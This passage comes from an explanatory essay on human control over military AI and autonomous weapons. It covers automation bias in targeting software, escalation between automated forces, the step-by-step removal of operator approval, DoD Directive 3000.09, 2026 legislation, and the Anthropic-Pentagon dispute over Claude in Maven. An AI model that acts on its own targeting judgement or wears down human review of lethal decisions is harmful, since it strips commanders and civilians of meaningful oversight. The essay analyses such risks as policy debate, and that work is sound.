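The debate also includes a soldier's account of a human mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers.

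Ramos argues from this experience that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse the sensors, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road, he says, might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to judge which from the context.

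Supporters of autonomy can draw the opposite lesson, since a trained person whose sources agreed still fired on his own side. Ramos himself writes that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The sources may have been less independent than they seemed, because a sniper who has just heard that the enemy is close will tend to see enemies. The air is also less simple than Ramos suggests, since the crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* both mistook aircraft for attackers.

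People make mistakes too, so they aren't clearly the better choice. In the article by Keating, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, says there were always bad intelligence officers, and that AI makes it much easier for them to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Someone supervising a drone might have the same problem.

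Software mistakes also tend to happen all at once. Suppose 500 pilots each have a 1% chance of mistaking a certain airliner for a bomber. On average, five of them will do so. If 500 aircraft share the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a fault causing this mistake, the average is still five, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 500. One update can repair the fault in every aircraft, if someone discovers it before the fleet meets many airliners.

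Delay can also kill people, for example when an interceptor waits for approval and misses a Shahed that then hits an occupied building. The case for letting software choose targets is strongest here, because airliners have not flown over Ukraine since 2022 and a Shahed has a distinctive shape, speed and route. Ukraine's own aircraft and drones would still need protection. The risk of delay usually doesn't justify letting software choose targets for an attack drone searching a street, because the drone can often leave and return later.

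### When both sides are automatic

Mako also warns of a "flash crash" on the battlefield, in which two automated forces respond to each other faster than anyone can intervene. The name comes from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall.

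How fast a battle grows depends on each side's rules for returning fire as well as on how quickly it responds. Suppose one side fires a single shot by mistake, and each reply takes five seconds. If both sides answer every shot with two, the twelfth reply, a minute later, would contain 4,096 shots, though the weapons in range would run out before then. If both sides answer each shot with one, they fire only 12 shots in reply during that minute. An officer who needs a minute to work out what is happening could still stop the one-for-one exchange with fairly limited losses.

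Commanders could require their software to stop after a set number of automatic shots until a person approves more. If each side set the limit at four, the two sides could fire at most eight shots before people took over. But a real mass attack would use up the limit immediately. There is also nobody who can pause both enemies at once, the way a stock exchange can halt trading for all its customers, and each side would worry that the other had set no limit.

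There is little evidence for this danger. In a war game for a 2020 RAND Corporation study, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but one game isn't enough to estimate how likely that is. Uncrewed weapons might even calm some crises. When Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. He had hours to change his mind. He would not have had that time if American forces had been programmed to attack the launcher at once, whether or not their aircraft carried crews.

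### How one function leads to the next

A force can hand the decision to kill over to a machine gradually, one function at a time. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI in Ukraine improved particular functions, such as navigation and target recognition, without making whole systems autonomous. Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, so there was no agreed point at which a drone would become one. Each new function solves a real problem. Image navigation gets the drone past the jammers, terminal guidance gets it to the target, and coloured boxes help the pilot find the target sooner.

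Each improvement to the other steps also increases the operator's share of the attack time. In the earlier example, suppose the operator examines a target properly and takes 30 seconds to approve it instead of 3. The whole attack then takes 125 seconds, and the operator accounts for 24% of it. If software cuts the search from 60 seconds to 20 and identification from 15 seconds to one, the attack takes 71 seconds and the operator accounts for 42%. The operator is no slower than before, but a commander who wants to save time will now look at the approval step first.

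Staffing also gives forces a reason to hand more control to software. Once five people can supervise 100 drones, a force will probably stop training the other 95 pilots it would need to fly them by hand. The Army made similar savings on Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War. If the software later proves unreliable, the force can't return to manual flying until it has trained pilots again, so giving the software more to do may look cheaper. People who never fly a drone by hand or search for a target themselves may also lose the ability to notice when the software does either task badly.

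When software runs a whole aircraft or ship, designers can leave out the crew's controls. A ship like the *Defiant* saves the space and weight of cabins, and its owner can send it where a crew would be in danger. But it has no room for a crew to take over if the software fails at sea.

Letting a drone attack without human approval may need no new hardware. Mako points out that militaries write their rules for equipment that changes little for years, while a software update can expand what a drone does within a week. A drone that recognises targets and steers itself into them already has most of what it needs to attack alone. Removing the operator's approval step could be a small change in the code, and a unit that is losing people because its drones are being jammed might make that change before anyone at headquarters has agreed.

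This handover is not inevitable. Ukraine apparently tried drones without a link in 2024 and did not adopt them widely, and the US Navy has kept a person between Aegis and its missiles for decades. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements should stay with people before they fully integrate the new systems. Reversing course is easiest while the staff and controls still exist. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the Air Force could quickly bar Patriot batteries from firing without permission because every battery still had a crew to receive the order.

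## Laws and policies on who decides to fire

A commander who wants to shorten or remove the approval step also needs to know whether the rules allow it. Most rules make a person responsible for an attack, but few specify how much time or evidence that person must have.

### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they accept its basic principles as binding custom. The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

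The rule on precautions matters most to someone approving a machine's proposal. Article 57 of the treaty applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Because these duties require an officer to find out facts about the target, approving the machine's proposal is not enough to fulfil them.

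"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a ship's officer with 15 seconds to decide has to check less than a planner with a week. Suppose software proposes 100 buildings, 10 of them wrongly, and a half-hour check of each would catch eight of the 10 errors. The checks would take 50 hours, about a day's work for six or seven people. If waiting a day would do little harm, a commander would struggle to argue that the checks weren't feasible. The treaty doesn't settle whether a force that created its own shortage of reviewers can use that shortage as an excuse.

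Courts judge commanders on the information available to them at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, would have expected. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation has therefore not automatically broken the law. Much depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the software, which is hard to establish if nobody has measured its error rate. Criminal liability is narrower because the International Criminal Court's main offences for unlawful attacks require intent or knowledge, so a careless approval can breach the duty to take precautions without being a war crime.

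These rules do not require a person to approve each shot. The law is stricter about the judgement behind an attack than about the human act that starts it. A captain who switches on an automatic mode can be the one who "decides upon" the attack, provided the conditions set in advance let the captain foresee what the ship will fire at.

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues that this law assumes a rational decision-maker who stays in control of the technology, whereas the software influences how real officers classify what is on the screen. Her example is a program that looks for threats by analysing how people walk. It could flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data, and an officer who already found the person suspicious would be unlikely to notice the error. Greipl thinks extra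 time for review would help but probably wouldn't be enough.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's policy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely operated armed platforms.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Many people think the directive does require one, and a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under it an operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported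 that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review process, but no major new limits.

The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this standard has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. Their reason is fair, since no single level could suit both an incoming missile and a warehouse. But the vagueness also means that an officer can't look up whether 20 seconds is too little time to exercise that judgment.

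The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has chosen. Just Security gives an example of how broad the second category might be. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out the operator's choice. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses radio contact must not attack targets that no operator had selected.

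### Senior review and its exceptions

A proposed autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The officials have to consider testing, training and the risk of failure. This review may not have been used much. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon can waive the review and that the directive requiring it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

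Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode designed for autonomous use, so a drone with such a mode switched off could still need the review. Human-supervised systems are exempt when they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. This second exemption covers most of the uses of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot described earlier.

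The defensive exemption applies only if the weapon selects objects, not people, as targets. Those objects can still have people inside, as did the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003, killing the two men aboard. The supervisor must also be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This requirement guarantees a means of stopping the weapon, but a supervisor with less than ten seconds may have no real chance to use it.

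Exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing and displays that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements help an operator's judgement more than the definitions do. Patriot's history suggests that how much they help depends on whether anyone acts on the test findings.

### Software that only recommends

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways argue that because the directive is about weapons, it misses software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, they write that officials have paid little attention to such software because they assume it preserves human judgement. In their view, the software has already narrowed the options by the time a person sees them.

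Oddly, the directive covers a guided bomb, because it steers itself to a target that someone chose, but not the program that put the target on the list, even if that program proposed a thousand other targets that day.

Defenders of the present rules reasonably reply that other rules already cover this software. The law of war applies to an attack whether the target came from a clerk, an informer or a model. American targeting procedures also include no-strike lists, estimates of civilian harm and legal advice. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully.

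The reply is right about who has the duty, but having a duty doesn't ensure that a person can fulfil it. A commander can't sensibly decide how much to rely on a list without knowing how often such lists are wrong, and the duty doesn't oblige anyone to find out beforehand. Minab is also a difficult example for this side, because all those procedures existed and the school still stayed on file as a military site. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April that opens the way to more use of AI in choosing targets.

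Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each attack that involves such software, and to require people to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. They also want legal reviews of the software itself and records of how it reached its outputs. Naming a person is the easiest of these measures to put into practice and probably the least useful by itself, since it could do no more than decide in advance who gets blamed. The review requirement comes closer to guaranteeing that a person makes a real decision, but "carefully" is about as vague as "appropriate".

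### Attempts to change the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

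The order gives mixed guidance on what the update should contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A force could meet that definition by watching what the weapon did and correcting it afterwards, without approving any attack beforehand.

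Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Defence Secretary Hegseth a week later. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked how the new text would prevent harm from autonomous weapons and from AI targeting recommendations. Gallego (2026) also warns that a host country might close its bases or airspace to US forces if an American weapon killed people there, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into such an attack. Most of this debate leaves out that danger. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress should put the human role into law.

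Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions on military AI for the annual defence bill. The House text would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover the software that the directive leaves out, but the Pentagon would write them.

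U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (2026), a bill on human judgment in autonomous weapons, the day before Trump signed the order. Small Wars Journal reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee then added an amendment by Kelly to the defence bill and approved the bill 18 to 9. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a serious attempt to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would need a way to supervise and stop the weapon, manual control if it failed, adequate data for monitoring it, and records of how it selected targets.

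A separate Senate clause would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS found that this phrase is not defined in the text. If both accounts are accurate, the Senate has defined the standard for weapons but not for planning software, where reviewers usually have more time. A fixed minimum review time would be dangerous for missile defence, but for planned strikes on buildings, Congress could require the reviewer to consult at least one source from outside the system that proposed the target.

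### International promises and the Geneva talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a legally non-binding American initiative from 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is broader than the directive because it expressly covers decision-support systems. It also mentions automation bias by name. The declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of that bias.

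The declaration contains no commitments on workload or time, so it does little to help an officer who has to approve the next target in 20 seconds.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American policy document from 2022 had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The difference matters in a case like Petrov's, because the warning he was judging could have informed such a decision. Under the 2024 wording, a state could automate his job entirely if a leader still gave the order. That leader might then have a few minutes to decide whether to act on a false alarm that nobody had questioned. The Senate's defence bill, as NOTUS describes it, would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear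 launch.

In 2013 states agreed to hold UN talks on autonomous weapons, and experts first met in Geneva the following year. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but according to Just Security, states couldn't agree on which weapons count as autonomous. In November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules but left open whether these will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

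How the new rules define an autonomous weapon may matter as much as their legal status. If the definition covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, a force could avoid the rules by having someone click "approve" for each target, however quickly.

| Rule | Legal force | What a person must do | What protects the chance to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding | Verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians | The duty to make every feasible check |
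| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Testing, training and clear displays |
| Senate draft on autonomous weapons | None unless enacted | Supervise the weapon and be able to stop it | Monitoring data and records |
| Political Declaration | Political promise | Use or approve AI with suitable training | Training against automation bias |
| US and Chinese nuclear statement | Political promise | Decide on nuclear use | Nothing specific |

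### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the software for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened the company's business with other military contractors.

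Each side had a reasonable concern. A military can't easily plan missions if a supplier might object to them, and elected governments usually decide how their forces fight. But "all lawful purposes" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own. A contract would have been harder to change without the company's agreement.

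Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have had little effect on the military's known use of Claude. Staff used it in Maven to help sort and summarise intelligence, and a person still approved the strikes. The restriction therefore had the same gap as the directive. It excluded weapons that fire without approval but allowed software that helps fill a target list, which someone may approve in seconds.

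The June presidential order supported the Pentagon's position. It requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

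By then the military was already replacing Claude. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, which seems right, since any supplier can fall behind or fail.

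The courts have reached different results because the Pentagon used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the designation under one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the order allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

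On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges found, with one dissent, "ample support" for the label, and that Anthropic was considering its options. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, not whether an AI system may choose a target.

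The change of supplier may affect the people reviewing targets more than the rulings do. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them", but he gave no error rates. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong now have to learn the weaknesses of its replacements during a war.
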